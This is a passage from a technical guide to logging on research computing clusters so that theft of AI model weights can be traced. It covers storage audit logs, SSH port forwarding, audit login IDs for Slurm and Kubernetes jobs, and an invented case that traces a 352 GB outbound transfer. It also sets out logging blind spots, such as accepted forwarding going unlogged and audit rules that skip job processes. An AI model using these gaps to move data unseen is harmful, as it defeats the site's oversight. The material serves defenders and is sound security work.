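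IBM Storage Scale, another widely used cluster file system, has an audit log that can cover opens, closes, renames, deletions and refused access attempts. Each entry includes the path, user, process ID and node. An administrator can limit the log to selected parts of the file system, which is useful because a training job may open millions of small files. For example, a site could log every access to its model weights but exclude the training data.

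| Record | What it adds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Lustre changelog | User, node and file | Bytes read; destination |
| Lustre job totals | Bytes read and written by each job | File names; destination |
| Storage Scale audit log | User, process, node and path | Destination |
| Object-store access log | Requester, object, bytes sent and client address | What the client did with the data |
| Flow record | Addresses, times and bytes sent | User and file |

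### Why a file read does not prove that the file left

Programs often read weights without sending them anywhere. An inference job has to load the weights before it can start, and a backup program reads everything. Even rsync can read an entire file and send only the small part that has changed. If 20 jobs each load a 1.4 TB model, the storage system may supply 28 TB in a morning without any weights leaving the cluster.

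An SFTP download is stronger evidence because the server normally sends the client the bytes it reads. But the client may be another machine in the same cluster, for example if Alice is moving files from a transfer node to a login node. The address in the session line usually shows whether the client is inside the cluster.

For other reads, an investigator has to compare the storage logs with the network records. Suppose one of Alice's jobs read all 1.4 TB of a model on a compute node between 02:00 and 02:20. If the node sent only 30 MB outside the cluster that night, it can't have sent the model. If it sent 1.4 TB to an unfamiliar address, theft is a serious possibility, although the investigator should check whether the job also read a data set of similar size. A 350 GB transfer would need the same attention because the compressed model is that size.

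The times may not match so closely. Someone could copy the weights into another directory in March, compress them in April and send the result in May under a different name. The storage logs for May would show only a read of the new file. The investigator would have to find out when it was created and which account had read the original weights before then, which is possible only if the site still has its March logs.

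## SSH port forwarding

Alice has started a notebook, a web page for writing and running code, in a Slurm job on the compute node gpu017. Her laptop can't reach compute nodes directly, so she runs `ssh -L 8888:gpu017:8888 login1` on it and points her browser at the laptop's own port 8888. Her SSH connection to the login node then carries the browser's traffic to the notebook.

A user who connects to a notebook server through a forwarded port may spend an afternoon running code on a GPU, and many notebook servers also offer a terminal in the browser. A recording of her SSH login contains at most an unused shell prompt. By default, OpenSSH logs the forwarded connection only if the server refuses it.

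### Local, remote and dynamic forwarding

Alice's command sets up local forwarding. The SSH client listens on a port on her laptop. Each time the browser connects to that port, the client sends the server a request to connect to port 8888 on gpu017.

Dynamic forwarding has no fixed destination. The client acts as a SOCKS proxy, a service that connects other programs to whatever address they specify. Alice could use it to view training dashboards on six compute nodes without setting up a separate port for each.

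Remote forwarding works in the opposite direction. The server listens on a port on the login node and passes each connection back to the client. This would let a compiler on the login node check its licence with a server in Alice's department.

| Type | Example command | Channel type |
|---|---|---|
| Local | ssh -L 8888:gpu017:8888 login1 | direct-tcpip |
| Dynamic | ssh -D 1080 login1 | direct-tcpip |
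| Remote | ssh -R 27000:licences:27000 login1 | forwarded-tcpip |

Local and dynamic forwarding use the same channel type, according to *sshd_config*, OpenBSD's manual for the SSH server's configuration file. The server can't distinguish between them, although many different destinations suggest dynamic forwarding.

Port forwarding channels have no shell or PTY, so a terminal recorder has nothing to copy. People who need only forwarding often add the `-N` option, which keeps the client from opening a session, so the login produces no recording.

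A forwarded connection can also carry a second SSH login. If Alice types "ssh -J login1 gpu017", her client connects through a direct-tcpip channel on the login node and opens a shell on gpu017. This is a common way to reach machines behind a login node. The inner connection is encrypted from Alice's laptop to gpu017, so a recorder on the login node can't read it. To see what she does in that shell, the site needs a recorder or a kernel log on gpu017.

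### What the OpenSSH server logs

The server writes a log line for every TCP forwarding request only at the DEBUG level, according to the source code in *serverloop.c* (Ylonen, 2024). The default level is INFO, and raising it to VERBOSE adds nothing about accepted requests. Most refusals appear at INFO, with details that depend on which setting caused them.

| Request | What the log contains at INFO |
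|---|---|
| Local or dynamic, accepted | Nothing |
| Local or dynamic, refused by AllowTcpForwarding | Destination; originating address as the client reports it |
| Local or dynamic, refused by PermitOpen | Destination; the client's network address and port |
| Remote, accepted | Nothing |
| Remote, refused by AllowTcpForwarding | Nothing |
| Remote, refused by PermitListen | Requested listening port; the client's network address and port |

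The originating address in the second row is usually 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses for itself, because the browser and the SSH client both run on the laptop. It doesn't help identify anyone, but the client's network address and port are more useful because they also appear in the server's login entry.

Older SSH servers log less about refused port forwarding. A 2019 source change, *For PermitOpen violations add the remote host and port to* (florian, 2019), added the client's address to the log entry for PermitOpen refusals and made the server log PermitListen refusals for the first time. A log line in *Why is my SSH port forwarding failing all of a sudden?* (Lewis, 2016) has the older format, which gives the destination but not the client.

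A site that wants to block TCP forwarding but still count attempts should therefore set "PermitOpen none" and "PermitListen none" and leave AllowTcpForwarding on. The server checks AllowTcpForwarding first, so turning it off would make the log entries less informative again. Forwarding to Unix sockets, which connect processes on the same machine, has a separate setting, AllowStreamLocalForwarding.

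### Logging accepted requests

Administrators have asked for a log of accepted forwarding requests for years. In *Add Port forwarding logging inside sshd* (julien.t43+bugzillaredhat, 2016), a Fedora user pointed out that the log recorded the user's connection but not the forwarding details. Fedora's OpenSSH maintainer called the idea reasonable but didn't want to maintain another patch, and the feature request expired in 2017. In *log port forwarding*, Lefevere (2017) needed the same log for a bastion, a machine that users pass through to reach a protected network. The log was still missing in April 2026, when a Red Hat engineer proposed another patch in *Extra OpenSSH logging for tracing SSH connections and tunnels* (Fridrich, 2026).

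Setting the whole server's log level to DEBUG would record the information, but OpenBSD advises against it because it violates users' privacy. The Fedora user also found the output unmanageable in production. Even then, the system's logging service may discard the DEBUG lines, as OpenBSD's does by default (Candler, 2025, *Increasing log levels in sshd via sshd_config(5)*).

The LogVerbose setting offers a narrower method. It forces detailed logging for particular functions in the source code and leaves the rest of the server at its normal level. The following line should cover the functions that handle TCP forwarding requests:

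```
LogVerbose *:server_request_direct_tcpip():*,*:server_input_global_request():*
```

The first pattern covers local and dynamic forwarding, and the second covers remote forwarding and a few unrelated requests. OpenSSH's developers intend LogVerbose for debugging and can rename the functions these patterns match in any release, so an administrator should test the line after every upgrade. The logging service also has to keep debug-priority messages.

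Some operating systems change OpenSSH's behaviour. CentOS patches the function that sets up remote forwarding, apparently to log successful requests. SSH's *Port Forwarding* reports that the company's own server logs each connection to a forwarded port at the informational level. A site should make one test connection of each type and read its log before relying on the table above.

An administrator who suspects that a forwarding is open can send the SSH server a SIGINFO signal, which makes it log its active channels and sessions. OpenSSH added this feature in October 2025, according to *release 10.1* (2025). Most Linux systems don't have SIGINFO, so the administrator would need to check whether the installed version accepts another signal. The log covers only the channels open at that moment.

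### Other records of a forwarded connection

NERSC's instrumented SSH server recorded forwarding requests as events tied to a login, but not the forwarded data. Campbell thought recording the data would be possible but perhaps impractical. In *Extra OpenSSH logging for tracing SSH connections and tunnels*, Rapier (2026) suggested this server in reply to Fridrich and said the San Diego Supercomputer Center had also deployed it. Rapier called the server's logging intrusive and warned that its performance patches could be hard to separate from the rest. A site that needs only a list of destinations probably shouldn't replace its SSH server to get one.

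A recording proxy such as Boundary stores the forwarded data itself in its raw recording file. If Alice's notebook uses unencrypted HTTP, an investigator could extract her code from that file with some work. If it uses HTTPS, the file contains only encrypted bytes.

A host-level connection log can instead record the connection to gpu017, because the SSH server on the login node makes it. In the same discussion, Bern (2026), in *Extra OpenSSH logging for tracing SSH connections and tunnels*, recommended using the Linux audit system and firewall rules to log users' outgoing SSH connections, since a site can't be sure which SSH program a user runs. The same tools can log connections that the server makes for local and dynamic forwarding. OpenSSH normally makes these from a process with the user's own ID, so the log can contain Alice's user ID, the process name "sshd" and the address of gpu017,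 but it can't identify the program on her laptop.

Flow records also show how much data moved. Suppose Alice downloads 40 GB of results through the notebook. One flow record shows about 40 GB going from gpu017 to login1, and another shows about the same amount going from login1 to her laptop. The second record combines every channel in her SSH connection, so it can't show which channel carried the data. But if the recording of her terminal contains only 200 KB of text, something other than the terminal carried almost all of the 40 GB.

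If the notebook runs on login1, there is no first record, because that traffic never leaves the machine. With remote forwarding, the final destination is on the client's side, so the cluster's flow records contain only the SSH connection.

| Record | What it adds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented SSH server | The request and its destination, tied to a login | Volume and content |
| Recording proxy | All the forwarded bytes | Readable content, if the forwarded connection is itself encrypted |
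| Host-level connection log | User ID, process and destination address | Content and usually volume |
| Flow record | Addresses, times and byte counts | User, process, content and traffic inside one machine |

The notebook server may also log incoming connections. That log will probably show login1's address, not the laptop's, because the connection came from the login node. On a busy login node, hundreds of users share that address.

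### NERSC's channel counts

Campbell measured the largest number of channels in each session at NERSC during November 2010. Some users exceeded 50, mostly because they were browsing the web through their SSH connections. Campbell suggested that they might have been visiting social networking sites that their own institutions blocked.

Those counts are 16 years old, and browsers now combine many requests into one connection. But a single page can still load material from dozens of servers, and dynamic forwarding needs at least one channel for each. An alert for sessions with more than 20 channels would mostly flag ordinary web browsing. It would miss someone copying model weights through a tunnel, which worries the site most but needs only one channel. Destination and data volume are better triggers, and the volume alerts for file transfers also work here.

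### Restrictions in the server's configuration

The server permits all TCP forwarding by default. An administrator can restrict it with these settings:

- AllowTcpForwarding permits all TCP forwarding, none of it, only local or only remote. "Local" includes dynamic forwarding.
- PermitOpen lists the hosts and ports that local and dynamic forwarding may reach.
- PermitListen lists the addresses and ports on which the server may listen for remote forwarding.
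- DisableForwarding turns off every kind of forwarding, including graphical windows and access to the user's SSH keys, and overrides the other settings.

PermitOpen compares names exactly as the client sends them, without looking up their addresses. If the list contains only "gpu017:8888", the server refuses a request that uses the same machine's IP address.

OpenBSD cautions that disabling TCP forwarding doesn't improve security unless users also lose shell access, because they can install their own forwarding programs. Miller (2006), in *CVS*, made the same point when OpenSSH introduced PermitOpen. Users' own forwarding programs never appear in the SSH server's forwarding log, so a site that bans forwarding on its login nodes needs the kernel's audit log and a host-level connection log more than it did before the ban.

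Restrictions on forwarding are much stronger on a machine where nobody has a shell. Setting MaxSessions to 0 blocks shells, single commands and file transfers but still permits forwarding, which suits a bastion. Lefevere replaced users' shells with a harmless program for the same reason.

Several of these settings have had faults. DisableForwarding did not block the forwarding of graphical windows until April 2025, according to OpenSSH's *release 10.0*. In July 2026, OpenSSH fixed another fault that left network tunnels available under DisableForwarding if the administrator had turned them on separately. Administrators should therefore test the settings by trying a forbidden forwarding from an ordinary account.

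The ChannelTimeout setting closes forwarding channels that people forget to close, once they have been inactive for a set time, such as an hour. The client can still open new ones. Before August 2026, the server could ignore the setting when it was set in rules for particular users or groups, according to OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026).

### Three policies

Forbidding forwarding is the easiest option to configure but the most disruptive for researchers, who lose direct access to notebooks and dashboards and can no longer use "ssh -J". It can also affect remote desktops. According to *Disabling port forwarding*, an old ThinLinc guide, ThinLinc needs forwarding within the server machine. It can work without remote forwarding, but users then lose sound, local drives and printers. When forwarding is forbidden, the log contains only refused attempts. This is a poor choice for a general research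 cluster, where everyone has a shell, because some users will install other tools and the site will know less about what they do.

A list of named destinations preserves the common uses. This example allows two notebook ports and the usual port for TensorBoard, a training dashboard:

```
Match Group researchers
    AllowStreamLocalForwarding no
    PermitOpen *:8888 *:8889 *:6006
    PermitListen none
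```

The list omits port 22, so it also stops "ssh -J" from reaching compute nodes on the usual SSH port. Its main drawback is maintenance. When several people run notebooks on one node, each notebook needs its own port, and PermitOpen doesn't accept port ranges. A site with 200 nodes and 20 ports on each would need 4,000 entries. The asterisks avoid that, but they also allow those ports on machines outside the cluster, so a firewall has to block those connections. Researchers with unusual tools have to request a new entry and wait. The log records refused requests and their destinations, but recording accepted requests still requires LogVerbose or a host-level log.

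The third policy is to replace forwarding with an authenticated web gateway, such as Open OnDemand or JupyterHub. Alice logs in through her browser and asks for a notebook. The gateway starts it as a Slurm job and passes her traffic to the compute node. Most researchers find this easier than typing an SSH command, and it leaves the best records. The gateway can log her user name, the time and the page she requested, and Slurm records the job. The gateway's log won't contain the code she runs, because notebooks send it through a long-lived connection that a web server normally logs as a single request. Linux kernel logs on the compute node can capture the programs her code starts.

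The gateway needs staff to run it, and it is an attractive target because it handles everyone's traffic and can start jobs in their names. It also supports only the applications the site has set up, so a researcher who wants to connect a debugger on a laptop to a running job will probably still need forwarding.

For a general cluster, the best choice is probably a gateway for notebooks and dashboards, a short list of permitted destinations for everything else, and a host-level connection log on the login nodes. Campbell suggested studying users' forwarding to find services that NERSC could deliver differently, and a site can use its own connection log the same way to decide what to add to the gateway next. A site can reasonably forbid forwarding altogether on a small group of machines that holds valuable model weights, provided few people have shells there and the gateway covers their daily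 work.

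## Linking the records to a person and a job

A kernel log entry from a compute node might show that a Python program started at two in the morning. An investigator then has to find out who started it and which job it belonged to. The audit login ID identifies the account behind any process that descends from a login. But batch jobs usually don't descend from one, and many published audit rules exclude processes that have no login ID.

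### How Linux sets the login ID

When Alice logs in over SSH, the server calls PAM (Pluggable Authentication Modules), a set of add-ons that check users and prepare their sessions. One of them, pam_loginuid, sets the login ID to Alice's user number, say 1207. Every program she starts inherits it. If she becomes root with sudo, her user number changes to 0 but her login ID stays 1207.

According to Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid(8)*, administrators should use the module only in programs through which users enter the system, such as sshd and the cron scheduler. Adding it to su or sudo would replace Alice's login ID with that of the account she switched to. Because cron is one of these programs, scripts it runs for Alice at night also have her login ID.

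The kernel assigns each login a session number, which the audit log calls "ses". tlog stores this number with its recordings, so an investigator can match a recording to the audit log entries from the same login.

A process that has never been through this step has a login ID of -1, which appears in the log as 4294967295 because the kernel stores the ID as an unsigned 32-bit number. The audit system treats -1, 4294967295 and "unset" as the same value, according to STIG Viewer's *Successful/unsuccessful uses of the openat system call in TOSS must generate an* (2026).

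### Why jobs and containers may have none

Slurm's compute-node service, slurmd, normally starts when the machine boots and has no login ID. When slurmstepd switches to Alice's user number to run her script, the login ID stays unset. Her login ID on the login node can't carry over, because sbatch sends only a request to the controller. Her job should therefore run with user number 1207 and login ID 4294967295, the unset value.

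Setting UsePAM=1 in slurm.conf can change this. Slurm then sends jobs through PAM, as Ryan explained on Slurm's mailing list in 2018. If the PAM rules in /etc/pam.d/slurm include a session line for pam_loginuid, each job should receive its owner's login ID.

*SLURM disregards LDAP configured via SSSD* (Talirz, 2023) describes fixing a problem with user accounts by turning on UsePAM and linking Slurm's PAM file to sshd's. The sshd file usually includes pam_loginuid, so the change probably gave jobs a login ID too. UsePAM can also stop jobs from starting. *WIP*, a proposed change to a cluster's configuration by rarias, reports that the setting worked on one group of machines but produced a PAM error on another.

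An administrator can check the result by running this command as an ordinary user:

```
srun cat /proc/self/loginuid
```

If it prints 4294967295, jobs have no login ID. If it prints the user's own number, PAM has set the login ID. Any other number needs investigating. For example, an administrator who starts slurmd by hand from a shell can pass their own login ID to every job on that node.

Kubernetes containers have the same gap. The container runtime doesn't call PAM when it starts a container, so no PAM setting on the machine can close it. A sample log entry in Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with Seccomp* shows a program in a pod whose login ID and session number are both 4294967295. Samples from Sidero Labs, which makes an operating system for Kubernetes, show the same values for the program that sets up the container. A shell that Alice opens with kubectl exec also starts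 through the runtime, so it should have no login ID either.

A container that runs as a child of the user's own process inherits whatever login ID the job has. Apptainer, which is common on Slurm clusters, runs containers this way.

### Audit rules that discard job activity

The US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes a security guide for TOSS, an operating system that US national laboratories use on their clusters. This is the central part of its rule for logging renamed files, as reproduced in Stigaview's *Tri-Lab Operating System Stack STIG V2R5*:

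```
-F arch=b64 -S rename -F auid>=1000 -F auid!=unset
```

The complete rule also contains an instruction to log each match and a label for searches. It logs a rename by a 64-bit program if the login ID is set and is at least 1000, where ordinary accounts usually start. The rule has to check that the ID is set because an unset ID is recorded as 4294967295, which is also greater than 1000. On a cluster where jobs have no login ID, the rule logs a rename that Alice makes in a login shell but not one that her job makes. The change list for the July 2026 version of DISA's *Tri-Lab Operating System Stack (TOSS) 4 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026) includes no changes to the audit rules.

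The same filter appears in the sample rules that CentOS distributes with the audit software. Tenable's *4.1.10 Ensure unsuccessful unauthorized file access attempts are collected* states that its benchmark rule excludes events from daemons. The filter makes sense on most servers, where a process without a login ID usually belongs to the system, but on a compute node such a process may well be the user's main calculation.

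A site can keep the original rule and add this one:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S rename -F auid=unset -F uid>=1000 -k job_delete
```

This rule logs renames by processes that have an ordinary user ID but no login ID. That includes most Slurm jobs and excludes system services that run as root. The site also needs a matching line for 32-bit programs and for each related system call, such as renameat and unlink.

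The added rule still misses containers that run as root, as many Kubernetes containers do. On machines with SELinux, a site can replace the rule's user ID test with a test for the label SELinux gives containers, typically "-F subj_type=container_t".

TOSS's rule for opening files logs only attempts that Linux refuses for lack of permission, although its title also covers successful ones. If Alice is allowed to read a model's weights, the rule creates no entry when her shell or her job opens them.

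#### How much the log grows

The added volume depends mostly on which events the site logs. The estimates below assume 50,000 jobs a day and 1 KB per event. The events-per-job figures are guesses, and a real cluster could differ tenfold.

| Event | Per job | Events per day | Added log per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| File renamed | 20 | 1 million | 1 GB |
| Program started | 200 | 10 million | 10 GB |
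| File opened | 5,000 | 250 million | 250 GB |

Most sites can handle the load of logging program starts. Logging file opens adds much more load, so a site may want to do it only for the directory that holds model weights. These are guesses, but an administrator can measure the actual load by running the new rules on a few busy nodes for a day.

### Other fields that link records

When the login ID is missing, an investigator has to combine other fields.

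| Field | What it connects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User number | Kernel, Slurm and storage records | Containers may use a different number |
| Control group path | A process and its job or pod | The kernel's audit log doesn't include it |
| Job ID | A recording, Slurm's records and the stored script | Slurm can reuse it |
| Pod identifier | A container and the Kubernetes Job that created it | Lookup may depend on the API audit log after the pod is gone |
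| SSH session number | A recording and kernel log entries on one machine | Numbering restarts when the machine reboots |
| Address and port | An SSH login and a flow record | Gateways can replace both |
| Time | Any two records | Clocks may disagree |

#### User numbers

User numbers work well if every machine gets its accounts from the same directory. SUSE, a Linux company, warns that the audit system doesn't handle renumbered accounts, so SUSE advises sites to retire old numbers instead of changing them. Giving a former employee's number to someone new creates a similar problem, because a search of old logs may show the new person's name.

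Containers can also cause audit logs to show the wrong user name. Red Hat's *Audit logs in enriched format log events for containers resolve to wrong* describes a container user and an unrelated host user who share the user ID 56789. The audit log gives the host user's name for commands run in the container. An investigator should therefore check whether a process ran in a container before trusting the logged name.

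#### Control groups and the new Slurm identifier

A control group is a set of processes whose resources the kernel limits and counts together. Slurm can create one for each job, and its path identifies the job. Andy (2018), in *Work-around for systemd-logind memory cgroup issues*, gives this example:

```
/slurm/uid_2540075/job_67119295/step_extern
```

A process's control group path contains the user number, the job ID and the part of the job the process belongs to. A process normally stays in its job's control group even if its parent exits, so the path is more reliable than tracing parent processes. But a collector has to save the path while the process is running. A collector that checks every few seconds will miss short programs, while a BPF-based tool can capture the control group when each program starts.

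By default, Slurm 26.05 replaces the job ID in the path with a SLUID, a newer identifier. Monitoring software that looks for the job ID may stop finding it after an upgrade, although SchedMD added an option in 26.05.2 to restore the old format.

The SLUID is the better identifier for investigations. It is unique to each run of a job and Slurm never reuses it, according to SchedMD's *Slurm CUG 2026* (2026). It therefore distinguishes the runs of a requeued job, which share a job ID. From version 26.05, sacct includes the SLUID in its JSON output. Since 25.11, Slurm has also passed it to the scripts that a site runs before and after each job, so one line there can log the SLUID, job ID, user and node together.

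#### Pod identifiers

Kubernetes gives each pod a unique ID, which appears in the names of some directories on the host and normally in the pod's control group path. A forum post, *Linux Auditd monitoring of file operations in mounted folder*, describes storage volumes whose paths start with /var/lib/kubelet/pods/ followed by an identifier. A program in the container usually opens files on these volumes by a different path, so the audit entries may not contain the identifier.

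An investigator can use the pod's ID to find the record of its creation in the API audit log, then trace the pod to Alice through its labels, which are better evidence than a shared service account.

### How pam_slurm_adopt handles SSH logins

Users sometimes connect by SSH to a compute node where their job is running, for example to see why it is slow. The programs they start there have a login ID if sshd uses pam_loginuid, but Slurm didn't start them. A PAM module called pam_slurm_adopt connects them to a job. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* describes how it works:

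1. Alice connects to gpu017, and sshd calls the module.
2. The module looks for Alice's jobs on that node. If she has none, it normally refuses the login.
3. If she has one job, the module chooses it. If she has several, it asks the Slurm service on the machine she came from which job started the connection.
4. The module places her SSH process in the chosen job's "extern" step, a part of the job reserved for outside processes.

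Her later commands inherit that control group, and Slurm counts their resource use towards the job and ends them when the job finishes. The module can also log the match. One sample entry lists the SSH process number, the user's name and the user's only job on the node.

The match is less certain when Alice has several jobs on gpu017 and connects from a login node. Login nodes often don't run slurmd, so the module can't find out which job she meant. By default, it chooses the newest, except on systems with version 2 of control groups, where it chooses the job with the highest ID. That may not be the newest job or the one she wanted to inspect. The matched job is therefore a guess in this case, though the user is still correct.

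The module requires PrologFlags=contain in slurm.conf, because Slurm otherwise doesn't create the extern step. It also depends on the UsePAM setting in sshd's configuration; the slurm.conf setting of the same name has no effect on it. Root can always log in, and a site can let other administrators bypass the module. Some forms of multi-factor authentication may prevent the module from placing a session in a job.

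Cloud customers should check whether the module is on. CoreWeave's *pam_slurm_adopt* warns that its Slurm service doesn't set up the module by default and that, starting with version 8.0, compute nodes accept SSH logins. Until an administrator configures the module, any user with a working key can start programs on a node without a job, and Slurm won't record those programs.

Upgrading to Slurm 25.11 broke pam_slurm_adopt at some sites. A user called hermes reported in *pam_slurm_adopt malfunct after slurm upgrade to 25.11* (2025) that SSH connections to a node with a running job hung and then closed. The module had found the right job but stopped before letting the user in. Garey (2025) announced a fix on 16 December in *Slurm version 25.11.1 is now available*, and a second affected site confirmed that it worked.

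This fault blocked logins, so it didn't create unlinked sessions by itself. But an administrator who turned the module off to let users back in would have lost the link for every SSH login until the module was back on. A site that upgraded to 25.11 should check its PAM configuration for a temporary change that nobody reversed.

### Tracing an outbound transfer to a login

Suppose a site notices that gpu017 sent 352 GB to an unfamiliar address overnight. The site stores job scripts, records terminals and has added audit rules that keep job activity. An investigator finds these records, all invented and shortened here:

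```
login1 kernel log   21:58:03  login auid=1207 ses=612 addr=192.0.2.10
login1 recording    21:59:10  user=alice session=612
                              sbatch train.sh
                              Submitted batch job 48213
Slurm database      21:59:10  job=48213 uid=1207 node=gpu017
                              start=02:00:04 end=02:10:20
stored script                 job=48213 "python train.py"
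gpu017 system log   02:00:05  slurmstepd[88410]: [48213.batch]
gpu017 kernel log   02:00:05  pid=88431 ppid=88410 uid=1207
                              auid=4294967295 exe=/usr/bin/bash
gpu017 kernel log   02:00:06  pid=88502 ppid=88431 uid=1207
                              auid=4294967295 exe=/usr/bin/python3
file-system log     02:03:40  node=gpu017 pid=88502 uid=1207
                              open /proj/llm/model-4bit.safetensors
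flow record         02:04:00  gpu017:40112 to 203.0.113.7:443
                              352 GB, ended 02:09:00
```

The following table gives the match between each pair of records.

| Join | Matching fields | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Login to sbatch command | Machine and session number 612 | Very high, if the machine didn't reboot in between |
| sbatch command to Slurm record | Job ID, user and submission time | Very high |
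| Slurm record to stored script | Job ID and submission time | Very high |
| Slurm record to Python process | Node, user number, job ID in the system log and parent process numbers | High |
| Python process to file read | Node, process number, user number and time | High |
| File read to outbound flow | Node, time and approximate size | Moderate |

The Python process has no login ID, so the investigator traces its parent processes. Its parent is process 88431, the shell that ran the job script. That shell's parent is 88410, which the system log identifies as slurmstepd for job 48213. If the system log were missing, the user number, node and time would still point to Alice, but if she had two jobs running on gpu017 at once, a saved control group path would be what showed which job the process belonged to.

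The last join is the weakest because the flow record has no user or process number. The flow is slightly larger than the 350 GB model file, as expected with network overhead, and it began 20 seconds after the program opened the file. That is strong circumstantial evidence, but another program on gpu017 could have sent something of similar size. If Slurm had reserved the whole node for Alice's job, fewer other programs could have produced the flow. A host-level connection log that showed process 88502 using port 40112 would make the match nearly certain.

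#### If several people share the account

If Alice's whole team logs in as "llmteam", all the joins still work, but they lead to a shared account. The session number still identifies one login, and its network address may point to one person's laptop. The SSH server also normally logs a fingerprint of the key used to log in, so giving each person a separate key helps tell them apart.

The investigator would have much less evidence if someone had submitted the job through Slurm's REST interface. No recording would connect the job to a login. If three people were using the account at 21:59, the investigator couldn't tell them apart by user number, because it would be the same for all three in Slurm's records and in the process and file records.

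#### If Slurm has reused the job number

If Slurm has used job ID 48213 twice, joins on that ID could return the wrong Slurm record and script. Slurm's default maximum job ID is about 67 million, so a cluster running 50,000 jobs a day would take more than three and a half years to reach it. IDs can repeat much sooner if an administrator sets a lower maximum or the controller loses its saved state and restarts the count.

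The submission time of 21:59:10 on the right date normally resolves the ambiguity. A SLUID in the control group path would identify the exact run. Reused job IDs don't affect the joins from the Python process to the file read or from the file read to the flow, because neither join uses the job ID.

#### If two clocks differ by two minutes

If the login node's clock were two minutes behind the controller's, the recording would show the sbatch command at 21:57:10. The job ID would still link the command to Slurm's record, and the session number would still link it to the login. A two-minute difference between the controller and gpu017 wouldn't matter much either, because the system log contains the job ID.

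The flow record is more vulnerable to clock error. If the network collector's clock were two minutes slow, the transfer would appear to start at 02:02:00, 100 seconds before the program opened the file. An investigator who trusted both clocks might wrongly conclude that the file couldn't have been the source.

The investigator can measure the difference between the clocks using a connection that both systems logged. For example, if gpu017 recorded an SSH login from one address and port at 01:30:00 and the collector recorded the same connection at 01:28:00, the collector was about two minutes slow. Adding two minutes to the collector's times puts the start of the transfer at 02:04:00.

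## Choosing what to log and testing the coverage

Turning on every log that could help an investigator is impractical for most sites. By the rough estimates in the previous section, logging every file that jobs open would add 250 GB a day on a busy cluster, 25 times as much as logging every program start. Logging can also slow jobs. US government guidance on choosing what to log changed substantially in 2026.

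### The ranking in NIST's draft

*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) is the May 2025 draft of NIST's adapted security controls, SP 800-234. It ranks the four zones of a cluster by how much logging each should get, with management first, then access, data storage and computing. A site that followed this order on a tight budget would log least on the compute nodes, where jobs run, and in storage, where jobs read their files.

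The draft's main reason is performance. A parallel job does the same thing on many machines at once, so its log entries are often nearly identical. For example, one srun command that starts eight processes on each of 1,000 nodes can produce 8,000 such entries. The draft advises sites to look for duplicates and lets them log fewer events where they can tolerate the risk. It advises more caution with records of administrators' privileged actions, because dropping those may be riskier.

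Even a small slowdown is expensive on a large job. The processes in a training run regularly wait for one another, so a delay on one node can hold up all the others. If logging slowed a 30-day run on 1,000 GPUs by 1%, the run would need another 7,200 GPU-hours, or about $14,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

Better software can reduce this overhead. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents NITRO, an auditing system designed to make tampering detectable at high system loads. It also presents a variant that lowers the overhead further by reducing the log inside the kernel. A site should still time its own parallel jobs with logging on and off, because a test on one machine can't show how delays spread between nodes.

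### The case for more logging around model weights

Under the draft's rules, ordinary users can't log in to the storage servers. They reach their files through a file system that other machines mount. Someone with a stolen account therefore needs only a login and one sbatch command in the access zone to start a job that reads a model's weights. The job then reads the weights, and may upload them, in the two zones with the lowest priority.

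Logging access to weights also produces far less data than logging all file access. Suppose a model consists of 280 files, and 20 jobs a day load it with 32 processes each. If every process opens every file, the log grows by about 180,000 events or 180 MB a day, less than a thousandth of the 250 GB a day from logging all file access.

The draft's order is therefore reasonable for most of a research cluster, but a site with valuable weights should log the directory that holds them, and the compute nodes that can read it, as much as it logs the management zone.

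### New federal rules

The ranking above comes from the draft of SP 800-234. NIST published the final version, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), on 4 May 2026, and anyone who has to follow it should check its entries for controls AU-2 and AU-3. The draft's ranking relied on memorandum M-21-31 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and on a guide to it from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). OMB withdrew the memorandum 18 days after NIST published the final version.

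OMB's *M-21-31* (2021) set maturity levels for agencies' logging. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) cites a government audit that found 20 of 23 agencies had missed the August 2023 deadline for the third level. Agencies blamed a lack of staff, technical problems with logging and limits on sharing threat information. Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, gives cost as a reason for withdrawing *M-21-31*, because agencies had to keep vast amounts of data without a clear use for it.

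That document is the replacement, M-26-14. It applies to federal agencies and to systems that others run for them, but not to national security systems. A university or AI company that runs no system for an agency doesn't have to follow it, but it is still a useful benchmark.

M-26-14 directs CISA's guidance to emphasise high-value assets and high-impact systems wherever they are, without ranking the zones of a cluster. It also requires logs that can identify who performed an operation, which data they accessed or changed, and how much data an incident affected. If model weights are stolen, an agency can hardly determine how much data was affected without records from its storage or compute nodes. The new memorandum therefore strengthens the case for the exception, though the performance argument still applies to ordinary jobs.

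The memorandum measures coverage as a percentage of machines, which can mislead on a cluster. If a cluster had 1,000 compute nodes and 20 other machines, an agency that logged only the 20 would cover 2%, below the 50% that the first level requires. An agency that logged only the compute nodes would cover 98%, enough for the top level on this measure, but would miss the scheduler and every login node. Each agency decides in its own logging plan which records each machine must produce, so compute nodes count as covered even if the plan requires only a few records from them.

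CISA published its Logging Reference Architecture on 20 August 2026. Agencies had to submit their plans by 18 November (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*) and must reach the first maturity level by 18 December. CISA wants them to start from the questions they will need to answer in an incident. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* explains that a connected log source can still be useless if its data arrives late, lacks details or has unreliable timestamps. CISA also warns against using a search platform as the only log store, because processing logs on arrival can remove details investigators need later.

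### A minimum set of records

The choice of records below is a judgement, not a NIST or CISA requirement. It prioritises records that identify a person or connect to other records over records that store content.

| Path | Minimum record | Addition where weights are stored |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal sessions | Logins; recordings of administrators' sessions | Recordings of all sessions |
| Single commands and scripts | Program starts on login nodes, with arguments | Program starts on every machine that can read the weights |
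| Slurm jobs | Accounting records, submit lines and job scripts; program starts on compute nodes | A read-only copy of the code |
| Kubernetes jobs | API audit log with full Jobs and pods, and metadata for other requests | Recordings of kubectl exec |
| File transfers | Path and byte counts for each SFTP transfer; flow records | A hash of each weight file; alerts when someone opens one |
| Port forwarding | Connections from login nodes, with user ID and destination | Alerts on new destinations |
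| File reads by jobs | None | File-system audit log for the weights directory |

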